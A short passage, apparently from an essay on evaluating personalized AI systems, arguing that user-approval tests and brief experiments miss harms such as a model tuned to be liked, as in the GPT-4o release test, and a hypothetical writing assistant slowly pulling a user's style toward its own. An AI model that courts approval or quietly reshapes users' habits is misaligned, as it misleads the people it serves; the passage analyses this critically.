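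Even an experiment with real users can mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's test before the GPT-4o release did. It measured whether people liked the new model, and they did. Ruth's assistant would have to measure more than her edits. For instance, it could occasionally ask her, a week after she sent an email, whether she is still happy with it.

A short experiment also can't reveal slow changes. Milli and colleagues compared two sets of tweets at a single moment, but over the years an algorithm influences whom people follow and what they post, which changes the chronological set too. Similarly, comparing Ruth's edits on personalized and ordinary drafts wouldn't reveal that her own writing was drifting towards the assistant's, because the drift would affect her edits to both.
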